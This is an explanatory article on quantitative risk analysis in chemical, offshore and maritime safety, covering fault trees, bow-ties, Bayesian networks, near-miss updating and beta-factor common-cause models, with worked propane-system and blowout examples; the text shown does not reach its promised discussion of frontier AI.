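# Bayesian network risk analysis in offshore, chemical process and maritime safety, and what it suggests for frontier AI

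## Fault trees, bow-ties and Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a graph of uncertain variables linked by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Since about 2000, engineers who study accidents at chemical plants, on offshore installations and at sea have built such networks to supplement or replace two older diagrams, the fault tree and the bow-tie. They wanted to estimate the chance of an accident when several safeguards can fail for the same reason, and to revise the estimate as they gained experience. Researchers have since begun to build such networks for the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

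These industrial accidents are rare and severe. In 2022 the European Union had 11,059 sites with enough dangerous substances to fall under the Seveso III Directive, its law on major industrial accidents. The European Commission (2025) counted 62 major accidents and 24 near misses from 2019 to 2022 in *Implementation and efficient functioning of Directive 2012/18/EU*. That is about one major accident a year for every 700 sites. The true rate is probably higher, because the count leaves out cases still under investigation.

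The managers of a single plant therefore cannot learn its accident rate by counting accidents. They have to break the accident down into smaller failures that happen more often, estimate how likely each one is, and combine the estimates. Some of these are failures of barriers, which are technical, human or organisational measures meant to prevent an accident or limit its consequences. Engineers call this quantitative risk analysis, and use it to calculate how often to expect accidents of a given severity at a facility or in a waterway.

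### Fault trees

A fault tree starts from an unwanted "top event", such as losing control of a gas supply, and traces it back to basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Gates connect the events. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur, and an OR gate's output occurs if at least one does. Engineers have used fault trees since the mid-1960s, and *Modelling complexity in system safety* (Tolo and Andrews, 2025) describes fault trees and event trees as still the standard approach in many sectors.

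For two events A and B, the probabilities at the gates are:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

*Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025) explains that the vertical bar in P(B | A) means "given that". In most fault trees, the analyst assumes the basic events are independent, so P(B | A) equals P(B), and the probability that both events occur is P(A) multiplied by P(B).

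*Safety analysis in process facilities* (Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte, 2011) compared fault trees with Bayesian networks on a small propane system. Zerrouki, Estrada-Lugo and colleagues reviewed 160 publications for *Applications of Bayesian networks in Chemical and Process Industries* (2019) and found that this paper was the most cited. *Understanding industrial safety* (Smith, Veitch and colleagues, 2017) later used the same system to compare both methods with a third. The numbers below come from the doctoral thesis of the 2011 paper's first author, *Dynamic Safety Analysis using Advanced Approaches* (Khakzad Rostami, 2012), which includes a version of the paper.

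In this system, propane flows from an evaporator to a scrubbing column, which has to stay at a set pressure. An automatic valve controls the flow. A pressure transmitter feeds a controller, whose signal passes through a relay to an actuator that moves the valve. If this automatic control fails, an operator can close a manual valve.

Five basic events can disable the automatic side: a failure of the transmitter, the controller, the relay, the actuator or the valve itself. Any one is enough, so an OR gate connects them. The probability that all five parts work is 0.2674, which leaves 0.7326 for a failure of the automatic side. The manual side fails if the operator does not close the valve (0.2696) or if the valve has a mechanical fault (0.1393), and these combine to 0.3713. Control of the feed is lost only if both sides fail:

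0.7326 × 0.3713 = 0.2720

Khakzad Rostami chose the system to illustrate a method and gives no time period for the probabilities. The value of 0.2720 is useful for comparing calculations, but it is not an estimate of a real plant's failure rate.

A fault tree also gives the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that cause the top event. The propane tree has ten, each pairing one of the five automatic failures with one of the two manual ones. The most probable pair is a mechanical failure of the automatic valve and an operator error, with a probability of 0.3403 × 0.2696, or about 0.092.

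The multiplication in the last step is correct only if the two sides fail independently. If the same maintenance crew neglects both valves, a failure of one makes a failure of the other more likely, and 0.2720 is too low. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two or more components or barriers fail because of one shared cause. *Bayesian Networks for Dependability Analysis* (Portinale and Bobbio, 1999; online edition 2013) calls the independence assumption the "major weak point" of fault trees. Analysts often choose pessimistic inputs to compensate. Tolo and Andrews object that the result then contains an unknown amount of caution, so it may be high enough to waste money or still too low to be safe.

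### Event trees and bow-ties

An event tree runs forward from an initiating event. It branches at each barrier, with one branch for success and one for failure, until every path ends in an outcome such as a near miss, a fire or an explosion. The probability of an outcome is the product of the probabilities along its path.

The loss of control in the propane system could serve as the initiating event. Suppose, for illustration, that three further barriers stand behind it and that each fails one time in ten. The path on which the first two fail and the third works then has a probability of 0.2720 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 0.0024. Now suppose that the first two barriers share a power supply, and that the second fails half the time when the first has failed. The same path is then five times as likely, with a probability of about 0.012, even though each barrier may still fail one time in ten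 overall.

A bow-tie is a fault tree and an event tree that meet at the same unwanted event, with causes on the left and consequences on the right. Its origin is uncertain. Hamburg University of Technology's *Bow-tie analysis* (2019) traces the first bow-ties to a course that the chemical company ICI gave in Australia in 1979. Interest grew after the 1988 Piper Alpha oil platform disaster, and Shell adopted the method in the early 1990s. The UK Civil Aviation Authority, in *The origins and evolution of the BowTie methodology*, connects the method with the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which barriers are slices with holes and an accident gets through where the holes line up.

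A bow-tie diagram shows how an accident could unfold and is easy to explain to people who have never done a probability calculation, which helped it to spread. Calculations based on it have the weaknesses of both the fault tree and the event tree that it combines. Ferdous, Khan and colleagues (2011), in *Fault and Event Tree Analyses for Process Systems Risk Analysis*, point to two basic assumptions behind such analyses, one about the likelihood of the input events and one about how the events depend on each other. Traditionally, each input gets a single exact probability, even when there is little data to support it.

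### The propane system as a Bayesian network

In a Bayesian network, each node is an uncertain variable, and an arrow from one node (the parent) to another (the child) means that the child depends directly on the parent. No path of arrows may lead back to where it began. A node without parents needs only a probability for each of its states. Every other node needs a conditional probability table, which gives the probability of each of its states for every combination of its parents' states.

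The graph and the tables together fix the probability of every possible combination of events. For variables A1 to An the rule is:

P(A1, …, An) = P(A1 | parents of A1) × … × P(An | parents of An)

Mathematicians call this the factorisation of the joint distribution, and it greatly reduces the number of probabilities an analyst must supply. The seven basic events of the propane system can occur in 128 combinations, so allowing for every possible dependence among them would require 127 separate probabilities. With no arrows between the events, seven are enough, and each added arrow requires more.

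To see the factorisation in the example, let A stand for a failure of the automatic side, H for the operator's error, V for a mechanical fault in the manual valve, M for a failure of the manual side and F for the loss of feed control. Then:

P(A, H, V, M, F) = P(A) × P(H) × P(V) × P(M | H, V) × P(F | A, M)

The last two tables contain only zeros and ones. M is certain if H or V has occurred and impossible otherwise, and F is certain if both A and M have occurred.

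Bobbio, Portinale and colleagues (2001) showed in *Improving the analysis of dependable systems by mapping Fault Trees into Bayesian Networks* that any fault tree can be translated into a Bayesian network. Each basic event becomes a node without parents and keeps its probability. An event that appears in several places in the tree gets only one node. Each gate becomes a node whose parents are the gate's inputs. The table for an AND gate gives a failure probability of one when all the parents have failed and zero otherwise, while the table for an OR gate gives one when at least one parent has failed and zero otherwise. Event trees can be translated too, so an analyst can turn a complete bow-tie into one network.

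Khakzad Rostami ran the propane fault tree, translated into a Bayesian network, through a commercial program. The probability of losing control was 0.2720, the same as before. This was expected because the network performed the same calculation, with the same inputs and gates and the same independence between basic events.

The network becomes more convenient once there is something to learn from. Suppose that control of the feed has been lost and an investigator wants to know how likely it is that the operator made an error. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

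P(H | F) = P(F | H) × P(H) / P(F)

If the operator has erred, the manual side has certainly failed, and control is lost whenever the automatic side also fails. P(F | H) is therefore 0.7326, and the calculation is 0.7326 × 0.2696 / 0.2720 = 0.7260. Statisticians call the probability before the evidence (here 0.2696) the prior and the probability after it (0.7260) the posterior.

| Basic event | Prior | Posterior after a system failure | Posterior after a system failure, with the alarm described below |
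|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure transmitter fails | 0.1647 | 0.2248 | 0.2248 |
| Pressure controller fails | 0.2818 | 0.3847 | 0.3847 |
| Pressure relay fails | 0.1538 | 0.2099 | 0.2099 |
| Actuator fails | 0.2015 | 0.2751 | 0.2751 |
| Automatic valve has a mechanical fault | 0.3403 | 0.4645 | 0.4645 |
| Operator does not close the manual valve | 0.2696 | 0.7260 | 0.1272 |
| Manual valve has a mechanical fault | 0.1393 | 0.3751 | 0.8905 |

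The probability of operator error rises sharply because the manual side can fail in only two ways, and operator error was the likelier of the two from the start. The rise contains no new information about operators, and the posterior is only as reliable as the prior. The posterior also describes a single failure that has already happened, so it doesn't show whether the operator's error rate for next year needs changing. To revise that rate, an engineer needs a record of near misses and failures over time.

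Portinale and Bobbio concede that an analyst could also calculate some of their posterior probabilities from a fault tree, though fault tree programs did not usually report them. Their example was a digital controller with three parallel channels, which had a 0.22053 probability of failing within 400,000 hours. Before any failure, the controller's input units were slightly more likely to be faulty than its output units (0.106 against 0.093). After the whole system failed, the input units were less likely to be faulty (0.172 against 0.204), because the input side had more redundancy and was less often the cause. An engineer who looked for the fault by ranking components by their ordinary failure rates would therefore check the input units before the output units, even though the output units were more likely to be faulty.

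Posteriors are also easy to misread or miscalculate. Khakzad Rostami looked for the most probable combination of all seven basic events after a failure and reported that the automatic valve, the operator and the manual valve had all failed. The thesis's own inputs rule this out. Once the operator has failed to close the manual valve, the valve's mechanical condition doesn't affect the outcome, and the valve is about six times more likely to be sound than faulty. The most probable combination is therefore failure of the automatic valve and the operator alone, the same pair already identified from the cut sets.

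### Adding an alarm

In the next step of the example the operator closes the manual valve only in response to an alarm. The alarm can stay silent, sound correctly because the automatic side has failed, or sound falsely while the automatic side is working. The operator's error now has its own conditional probability table, in which the probability of not closing the valve is 1 if the alarm is silent, 0.07 if it sounds falsely and 0.01 if it sounds correctly. In the factorisation, P(alarm | A) × P(H | alarm) replaces P(H).

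Khakzad Rostami chose the tables to keep the overall probability of an operator error at 0.2696, so all seven basic events have the same priors as before. Yet the probability of losing control falls from 0.2720 to 0.1179, according to the text of the thesis. The published posteriors fit a slightly lower figure, 0.1146, and a later passage gives 0.115, but the discrepancy does not affect the argument.

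The fall occurs because the thesis's figures imply that the alarm sounds in 99 out of 100 failures of the automatic side. When that side fails, the probability that the operator does not respond is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 0.02, compared with 0.2696 in the earlier model. The manual side then fails with a probability of 0.1564, and 0.7326 × 0.1564 gives 0.1146. The remaining "operator errors" now occur when the automatic side is working and the alarm is silent, so the operator leaves the manual valve open but has no need to close it.

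So the improvement comes from assuming that the plant has a very good alarm and an attentive operator. An engineer could have roughly allowed for this in a fault tree by replacing 0.2696 with 0.02. The network makes the allowance explicit and carries it through to the posteriors. After a failure, the manual valve is now the likely cause, with a probability of 0.8905, and the operator is an unlikely one, at 0.1272.

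Dependence can also work in the other direction. Suppose there is no alarm, and the operator errs only when the automatic side fails, perhaps because the same event disables the equipment and confuses the control room. The operator's overall error probability can still be 0.2696, but the probability of losing control is now 0.33. If operator errors are instead confined as far as possible to times when the automatic side is working, that probability is 0.10. The individual failure probabilities are the same in both cases, so a fault tree that treats the events as independent gives 0.2720 for both.

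A Bayesian network must give the same answer as a fault tree or bow-tie if both use the same inputs and the same independence assumptions. If a study reports different answers, somebody has added a dependence or some evidence, or has made a mistake. Whether an addition improves the analysis depends on how good the grounds for it were.

Fault trees can also be extended to represent dependence. Tolo and Andrews keep the fault tree, so engineers can go on using diagrams they already know. They build a small separate model for each group of events that depend on one another, use it to calculate the probability of every combination of those events, and feed these joint probabilities back into the calculation for the tree. Portinale and Bobbio had argued that a fault tree could not represent a power supply whose over-voltage damages a processor, whereas a network needs only an arrow from one to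 the other. Their claim holds for ordinary fault trees, which assume that events are independent, but less clearly for extended ones.

### What engineers hoped to gain

Arguments for using Bayesian networks in process safety are largely criticisms of the bow-tie. In *Dynamic safety analysis of process systems by mapping bow-tie into Bayesian network*, Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2013) criticize the bow-tie for being static and for leaving out dependence among basic events and barriers. They and later researchers claim three advantages for Bayesian networks.

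A Bayesian network can represent a shared cause, such as a cold night or a careless maintenance crew, as a single node with arrows to everything it influences. Reliability engineers usually take a cruder shortcut, the beta factor, which is the fraction of a component's failures assumed to affect all its redundant copies at once.

Barriers may also depend on one another, or on the event they respond to. An explosion can disable the sprinklers meant to put out the fire that follows, and a crew that has missed one warning may well miss the next. A Bayesian network can represent each of these influences with an arrow, including those that cross from the left side of a bow-tie to the right.

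The third promise is that a plant's staff could learn from precursors, which are near misses and minor incidents that could have become major accidents. Any one site has too few major accidents to provide much data, but precursors are more common, and each gives some evidence about which barriers work. An analyst can use these records to update the network's probabilities each year.

Some studies use a dynamic Bayesian network, which repeats the same graph for a series of time steps. Zerrouki and colleagues explain that arrows run from one time step to the next as well as within each step, so the state of a valve today can depend on its state yesterday. Dynamic networks suit equipment that wears out and situations that change quickly, such as a ship under way.

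To get these gains, analysts have to supply many conditional probabilities. A node with five yes-or-no parents has a conditional probability table with 32 rows. Plant records seldom cover more than a few of them, so analysts often use expert judgement for the rest.

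## Updating accident probabilities from near misses

Near misses give engineers more events to count than accidents do. Oil and gas companies in US waters reported 39 losses of well control from 2009 to 2021, an average of three a year, and one of them was the Deepwater Horizon disaster. From 2017 to 2021 they also reported 4,633 failures of the equipment that keeps wells under control, according to the National Academies' *Available Empirical Indicators of Offshore Industry Risk Profile* (2023). Only one of these failures led to a leak of fluid from a well.

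Near-miss records show how often individual barriers fail, so an analyst can use them to revise the probabilities in an event tree or Bayesian network.

### Two failures in twenty demands

Engineers call each occasion on which a barrier has to work a demand. Let p be the probability that the barrier fails on demand. Nobody knows p exactly, so the analyst describes it with a probability distribution, usually a beta distribution. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a / (a + b), and its density is proportional to

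p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1)

If the barrier fails r times in n demands, the probability of that record is proportional to p^r × (1 − p)^(n−r). Multiplying the two expressions gives another beta distribution:

Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r)

The analyst adds the number of failures to *a* and the number of successes to *b*, so the prior works like an imaginary earlier record of *a* failures in *a* + *b* demands.

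Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 99), with a mean of 0.01, and the barrier then fails in 2 of 20 demands. The posterior is Beta(3, 117), with a mean of 3/120, or 0.025. A Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior also has a mean of 0.01 but is equivalent to only ten earlier demands. With the same data, its posterior mean is 2.1/30, or 0.07.

Suppose the barrier faces ten demands a year and is backed by one more barrier that fails independently one time in a hundred. The accident frequency is then 10 × p × 0.01 a year.

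| Prior | Mean failure probability before | Mean after 2 failures in 20 demands | Accident frequency before | Accident frequency after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.01 | 0.025 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in 400 years |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.01 | 0.07 | Once in 1,000 years | Once in about 140 years |

Two analysts who start with the same best estimate and see the same record can thus reach updated estimates that differ almost threefold, because they had different confidence in the original estimate. With 200 failures in 2,000 demands, they would nearly agree, at 0.096 and 0.100, but few safety barriers face that many demands.

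The calculation also assumes that every demand is an independent trial with the same p. If one careless repair caused both failures, they are weaker evidence than two separate faults. And if the plant has since fixed the problem, the record no longer reflects the barrier's current condition.

When engineers count events per year rather than per demand, the equivalent prior is a gamma distribution with mean α/β. After r events in t years, the mean becomes (α + r)/(β + t). Khakzad Rostami demonstrated this rule on a bow-tie of a dust explosion at an Imperial Sugar refinery, using invented failure counts. Seven failures of a dust alarm in four years raised its estimated failure rate from 0.349 to 1.207 a year.

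In 2006, Meel and Seider applied Bayesian updating to event trees for chemical plants. In *Dynamic risk assessment using failure assessment and Bayesian theory* (2009), Kalantarnia, Khan and Hawboldt built on that work, using precursors to revise both the likelihood of the initiating event and the failure probabilities of the safety systems. Each barrier can have its own distribution, and the event tree multiplies the updated means, so this updating doesn't require a Bayesian network.

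### The mixing tank at Universal Form Clamp

Khakzad Rostami's thesis also updates a Bayesian network based on an accident in Bellwood, Illinois. On June 14, 2006, an operator at Universal Form Clamp was heating heptane and mineral spirits in an open tank when vapour spilled over the rim and spread along the floor. It ignited about ten minutes later, just after a delivery driver walked in. The driver died of burns, and two employees were injured. The CSB's investigation report, *Mixing and Heating a Flammable Liquid in an Open Top Tank* (2007), concluded that the temperature controller had most likely malfunctioned, allowing steam to heat the mixture to its boiling point.

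On the left side of the thesis's bow-tie diagram, vapour overflows only if the automatic temperature control, the operator's manual control and the ventilation all fail. Their failure probabilities are 0.2546, 0.0886 and 0.0745, calculated from component probabilities that the thesis attributes to a handbook of offshore equipment reliability. Multiplied together, they give a probability of 0.00168 that all three fail. The right side has an ignition barrier, a sprinkler and an alarm. The outcome depends on which of them work, and the eight possibilities range from a safe evacuation to a fire with many deaths and heavy damage.

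The alarm fails with a probability of 0.0013 if the vapour has ignited, but 0.225 if there is only unburnt vapour to detect. The alarm node in the network therefore has arrows from both the overflow and the ignition. The thesis's results imply that ignition follows one overflow in five, which makes the alarm's average failure probability about 0.18. An analyst who used this average in both cases would overstate the probability of the worst outcome by a factor of about 140.

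With the dependence included, the probability of the worst outcome is:

0.00168 × 0.2 × 0.04 × 0.0013 = 1.75 × 10⁻⁸

The factor of 0.04 is the sprinkler's failure probability in a fire. The bow-tie gave the same result as the network, because an event tree can also have different alarm probabilities on different branches. *Probabilistic model data of time-dependent accident scenarios* (Mancuso, Compare and colleagues, 2019) reused the case with an ignition probability of 0.1, which halves the figure.

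The real plant had much weaker protection. CSB found that the tank had no high-temperature alarm and the plant had no manually activated alarm to warn employees. Most of those who escaped left after seeing or smelling the vapour. Both exhaust-fan belts had broken before the accident, and the fans could not have removed so much vapour even with working belts. If an analyst enters the ventilation as failed, the probability of an overflow rises from 0.0017 to 0.023. An analyst would have learned more about the danger by inspecting the fan belts than from the generic failure rates.

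Nuclear engineers use the same kind of calculation to grade near misses. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) describes how an analyst takes an observed event, such as a small coolant leak while an emergency generator is out of action, and treats it as certain. The model then gives the probability that the event would have led to core damage. The analyst can grade a single event this way without revising any failure rate.

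Khakzad Rostami revised the failure rates in the mixing-tank network using a hypothetical record of four years of operation. In the first two years, the plant had five overflows, of which four ended in a safe evacuation and one in a fire with few deaths. In the fourth year, there was another safe evacuation and a fire with many deaths. The probability of the worst outcome, which had still not occurred, rose by four orders of magnitude over the four years.

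Khakzad Rostami concluded that this outcome could be expected in the near future unless the plant improved its safety measures. But a ten-thousandfold increase from 1.75 × 10⁻⁸ gives a probability of only about 1 in 5,700. The five overflows in two years are more striking, because the plant's model had put the probability of an overflow at 0.0017. Managers would know from those overflows that something was wrong, even without a Bayesian network.

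The size of the increase also depends on how the analyst counts uneventful operation. The evidence for the first two years includes the five overflows but not the batches that went well. Suppose the prior for the probability of an overflow has a mean of 0.0017 and the weight of ten batches. Five overflows in five batches would raise the mean to 0.33, while five in 500 batches would raise it to 0.01.

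Other studies have also used invented or subjective records. *Dynamic modeling of TENORM exposure risk during drilling and production*, which deals with radioactive material in oilfields, assumed ten years of precursor data in consultation with technical experts. *Dataset for estimating occurrence probability of causations*, on plugged oil and gas wells, used workshop participants' scores from 1 to 10 alongside "demands" on a scale from 1 to 5. Such inputs can show that the calculation works, but the resulting probabilities are still expert opinion.

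### Blowouts in the Gulf of Mexico

Drilling has real accident precursors, such as kicks. A kick is an unplanned flow of fluid from the rock into a well, and it becomes a blowout when the crew can no longer control it. A project for BSEE, the US offshore regulator, studied deepwater wells begun from 2007 to 2009. It covered kicks and the reliability of blowout preventers, the large valve assemblies that can seal a well. *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators, Phase I and II* (Holand, 2017), also written for BSEE, examined losses of well control from 2000 to 2015 and sorted them by the type of work under way.

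Even rough counts can show that an estimate is impossible. In *Providing a comprehensive approach to oil well blowout risk assessment*, Satiarvand, Orak and colleagues (2023) used a Bayesian network with fuzzy inputs (vague verbal judgements converted into numbers). They obtained a kick probability of 6.60 × 10⁻³⁴, which is so low that nobody would ever have seen a kick if it were right.

No single rig has enough incidents for a reliable estimate, so researchers combine records from many. El-Gheriani (2017), in *Modeling Rare Events Under Uncertainties*, warns that simply averaging across sources can be misleading. A hierarchical Bayesian analysis instead assumes that each rig has its own failure probability and that the rigs' probabilities come from a common distribution, which the analyst also has to estimate. For rig i, with r failures in n demands, the model has three levels:

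rᵢ follows a binomial distribution with nᵢ demands and failure probability pᵢ

pᵢ follows Beta(a, b)

a and b follow a "hyper-prior", a broad distribution chosen before seeing the data

Suppose ten rigs have each had 100 demands. If every rig has had one failure, the rigs appear to be alike, and a new rig should get a strong prior around 0.01. If nine rigs have had no failures and one has had ten, the average is still 0.01, but the new rig could be very good or very bad. Its prior should be weak, such as Beta(0.1, 9.9), so that a few failures of its own can quickly change the estimate. The other rigs' records therefore help determine how strong the prior should be, which the analyst had to choose in the earlier example.

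Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri (2014), in *On the application of near accident data to risk analysis*, applied hierarchical analysis to offshore blowouts. They linked accidents and near accidents through a multinomial likelihood, which extends the binomial to more than two outcomes. If each kick ends in one of k ways, with probabilities q₁ to qₖ that sum to one, the probability of the observed counts is proportional to

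q₁^n₁ × q₂^n₂ × … × qₖ^nₖ

The probabilities must sum to one, so evidence about near accidents also changes the estimated probability of a blowout. This is Bayesian updating of outcome probabilities, as in the event-tree studies, and it doesn't require a Bayesian network. El-Gheriani used hierarchical analysis to estimate the probabilities and a Bayesian network to connect the events, for example in a collision between a ship and an iceberg.

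Near misses provide the least information about the last barrier, because earlier barriers stop most incidents before they reach it. Suppose the first barrier stops 92 of 100 kicks and the last barrier stops the other eight. With a Beta(1, 99) prior on the last barrier's failure probability, those eight successes lower the mean only from 0.01 to 0.0093, so the estimated frequency of blowouts still depends heavily on the prior.

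Khakzad, Khan and Paltrinieri report that their method outperformed conventional approaches. A convincing test would fit each method to earlier years and compare its forecasts with later blowouts. Researchers in this field sometimes use much weaker criteria. In *Precursor-based hierarchical Bayesian approach for rare event frequency estimation*, Yang, Khan and Lye (2013) compared hierarchical and conventional updating on the Deepwater Horizon accident. They called the hierarchical method more effective because it made fuller use of sparse and indirect data, responded more strongly to changes in the precursors, and allowed for differences between data sources. None of these reasons shows that its estimates were more accurate, and responding strongly to precursors also makes a method sensitive to errors in the precursor data.

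Forecasts of such rare events are hard to test. If losses of well control average three a year, a year with none or six is unremarkable. It would take many years of records to show that a forecast of three was better than a forecast of four.

### Missing reports and reporting drives

The records are incomplete. US rules require offshore operators to report failures of the safety valves that shut in producing wells. Operators reported 225 failures in 2019 and 101 in 2020. According to the National Academies, federal statisticians checked other sources, including records of violations, and estimated that operators had left out almost 35% of failures in 2019 and more than 41% in 2020. The true numbers would be about 346 and 171. An analyst who updated the valves' failure rate from the reports alone would have underestimated it by more than a third over the two years.

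Missing reports can make a barrier look better or worse than it is. In the earlier example with the weaker prior, the estimated failure probability was 0.07 after 2 failures and 18 successes. If staff hide one failure, the estimate drops to 0.04. If they report both failures but only nine successes, it rises to 0.10. Successes are easy to miss because there is often nothing to report when a barrier works.

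A change in reporting rules can look like a change in risk. Reported fires on US offshore installations rose from 71 in 2017 to 117 in 2021 while the number of platforms fell, so the rate per platform roughly doubled. The regulator attributed the increase partly to controlled fires during welding and similar work, and partly to a 2019 notice clarifying that soot, charring or even a smell could count as a reportable fire. A network updated each year with these counts would have shown a growing fire hazard.

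Reports of failures in well control equipment fell from 995 in 2019 to 633 in 2020 and 389 in 2021. In 2021 reports fell by 39%, while the number of new wells fell by only 9.5%. The equipment may have improved, or companies may have reported fewer of its failures.

A Bayesian network can include the reporting rate as a separate node, to allow for the possibility that a rise in reports reflects better reporting rather than more failures. Reports alone can't distinguish the two, so the analyst needs outside evidence, such as the violation records that revealed the missing valve failures. It is sometimes better to analyse doubtful data separately. In *Comparative Assessment of Severe Accidents Risk in the Energy Sector*, Spada, Burgherr and Hirschberg did this for Chinese coal accidents because of strong under-reporting before 1994.

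### Near misses that have little to do with major accidents

Even a complete record of near misses may cover the wrong events. *Application of Bayesian Networks and Information Theory*, a study of mid-air collisions, is based on the principle that near accidents and major accidents share initiating events and contributing factors. In a network, a near miss can change the probability of an accident only if the two are connected in some such way.

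The National Academies note that experts do not regard trends in ordinary workplace injuries as a sign of the risk of major blowouts, explosions or spills. They consider barrier failures more relevant, but caution that even these are not directly related to the probability of a major accident, because several layers of defence usually stand between a barrier failure and an accident. They judged that the US offshore data were still not mature enough to estimate the industry's overall risk, so assessors had to rely on qualitative indicators and expert judgement.

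In the accident example, 2 failures in 20 demands raised the estimated accident frequency sevenfold with the weaker prior, from once in 1,000 years to once in about 140. If only a tenth of the site's accident risk involves that barrier, the estimate for the whole site rises to once in 625 years. A company that applied the sevenfold increase to its whole accident risk would overestimate the accident frequency more than fourfold.

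Khakzad, Khan and Amyotte (2015) tried to choose precursors more systematically by using information theory to find the near accident that is most informative about a given major accident. They then built predictive scenarios from the record of that near accident. They report verifying the method on Gulf of Mexico blowouts before applying it to dam breaches. But the choice of precursor still depends on the quality of the data and of the model of how accidents develop.

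### From plant records to simulation

Modern plants record far more than their staff write in incident reports. *Don't Miss Important Warning Signs*, an editorial from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, describes a method for finding near misses in a plant's alarm database. Engineers trace each abnormal event through an event tree of the safety systems, then use Bayesian analysis to estimate each system's failure probability and the chance of an accident. Automatic records avoid some of the bias in voluntary reporting. The editorial called the approach "still in its infancy" but predicted that its use would grow rapidly.

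Later researchers dropped the assumption that failure rates stay constant. Halim (2019) started with incident data from US offshore operations, then added near misses from one facility. Halim found that failures related to design flaws and inadequate job safety analysis were becoming less frequent, while most other contributors were getting worse. Better reporting may again account for part of any apparent deterioration in such data. *Modeling and mitigation of occupational safety risks in dynamic industrial environments* (2022) describes a model that combines incident records with preventive safety data and updates its estimates whenever new records arrive, even at irregular intervals.

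Seider has since turned to simulation. Sudarshan and Seider (2024) write in *Advancing Machine Learning in Industry 4.0* that near-miss data often help prevent accidents, but that more accurate estimates are needed and data on the rarest events are very scarce. They simulate a reactor with random disturbances and set a series of thresholds between its normal and unsafe states, such as increasingly high temperatures. From each point where a simulated run crosses one threshold, they start many new runs and record the fraction that reach the next. Multiplying these fractions gives the probability of reaching the unsafe state, much as an event tree multiplies the failure probabilities of successive barriers.

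Sudarshan and Seider then trained eight kinds of machine-learning model on results from two simulated reactors, so that the models could use current readings to estimate the danger and trigger alarms. Simulation can cover accidents that no plant has yet had, and it doesn't rely on people to report near misses. The accuracy of the probabilities depends on how well the equations and the assumed disturbances match a real reactor.

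## Common-cause failure in safety instrumented systems and blowout preventers

Many of the barriers on a plant or platform are safety instrumented systems. A sensor measures a quantity such as vessel pressure, a logic unit compares the reading with a limit, and a valve opens or closes if the reading passes that limit. The system is idle most of the time, so a stuck valve or dead sensor can go unnoticed until the next test or a real emergency. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure.

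The usual remedy is redundancy, such as fitting two sensors or two valves where one would do. This works well against random faults but much less well against causes that affect both copies, which often share a manufacturer, test procedure, technician and weather conditions. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem et al., 2015) describes an installation where several emergency shutdown valves closed too slowly during a fire. All of them took their hydraulic power from one unit, and a recent overhaul of that unit had probably left air in the lines.

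### The beta-factor model

Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures in one channel and τ the time between tests. A failure is equally likely at any moment between tests, so it lasts half the interval on average, and the channel is out of action a fraction λτ/2 of the time. With two independent channels, the probability that both have failed by time t after a test is about (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the interval.

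If a fraction β of the failures (the beta factor) strikes both channels at once, the average probability that neither works is about

((1 − β)λτ)² / 3 + βλτ / 2

If each channel fails once in a million hours, the tests are a year (8,760 hours) apart and β is 0.1, the independent term is 0.00002 and the shared term is 0.00044. Shared failures therefore make up about 95% of the total, which is about 0.00046.

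| System | Average probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| One channel | 0.0044 |
| Two channels, fully independent | 0.000026 |
| Two channels, β = 0.1 | 0.00046 |
| Three channels (any one is enough), β = 0.1 | 0.00044 |

If the channels were independent, adding a second would make the system about 170 times more reliable. With β at 0.1, the improvement is less than tenfold, and a third channel adds almost nothing because the model assumes that a shared cause disables every channel.

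The formula can still underestimate the risk. If a technician sets both sensors wrongly during a test, they are useless for the whole of the next interval rather than half of it, as the formula assumes, so the shared term doubles for such failures.

### Setting beta by checklist

The answer depends mostly on β, and few plants have enough failures to estimate it. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, requires analysts to allow for common-cause failures and supplies a checklist of about 40 yes-or-no questions on topics such as physical separation, equipment diversity, training and environmental testing. Each "yes" earns points, and a table converts the total into a β of 1% to 10% for sensors and valves, or 0.5% to 5% for logic units.

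The idea goes back to a method that Humphreys published in 1987, in which an analyst grades eight factors. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), which deals with digital controls in nuclear plants, gives a version of the scoring table in which the worst grade on every factor produces a beta factor of 0.3 and the best produces 0.001. The weights came from expert judgement.

A checklist is quick, and two analysts who give the same answers will get the same β. But Hauge and colleagues found the IEC version insensitive. Moving two sensors further apart may not change β, because it usually takes better scores on several questions to reach the next value in the table. Some of the questions are also hard to answer while a plant is still being designed.

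### Beta factors from Norwegian maintenance records

The same researchers, most of them at the Norwegian institute SINTEF, set out to measure beta factors in the field, which the oil industry had until then based mainly on expert judgement and figures from the nuclear industry. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six Norwegian oil and gas installations, in meetings of three to five days with the people who ran the equipment. They counted a common-cause event when similar components had failed for the same reason and the failures were discovered in the same test or at the same time.

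| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Range of beta estimates | Beta in the 2013 handbook | Beta suggested in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 10–24% | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves | 73 | 17 | 13–23% | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 36–52% | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 32 | 11–22% | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 16–27% | 7% | 15% |
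| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15–29% | 7% | 15% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 13–43% | 6% | 15% |

All the suggested values are at least twice the earlier ones and exceed 10%, the highest value the IEC checklist allows for sensors and valves.

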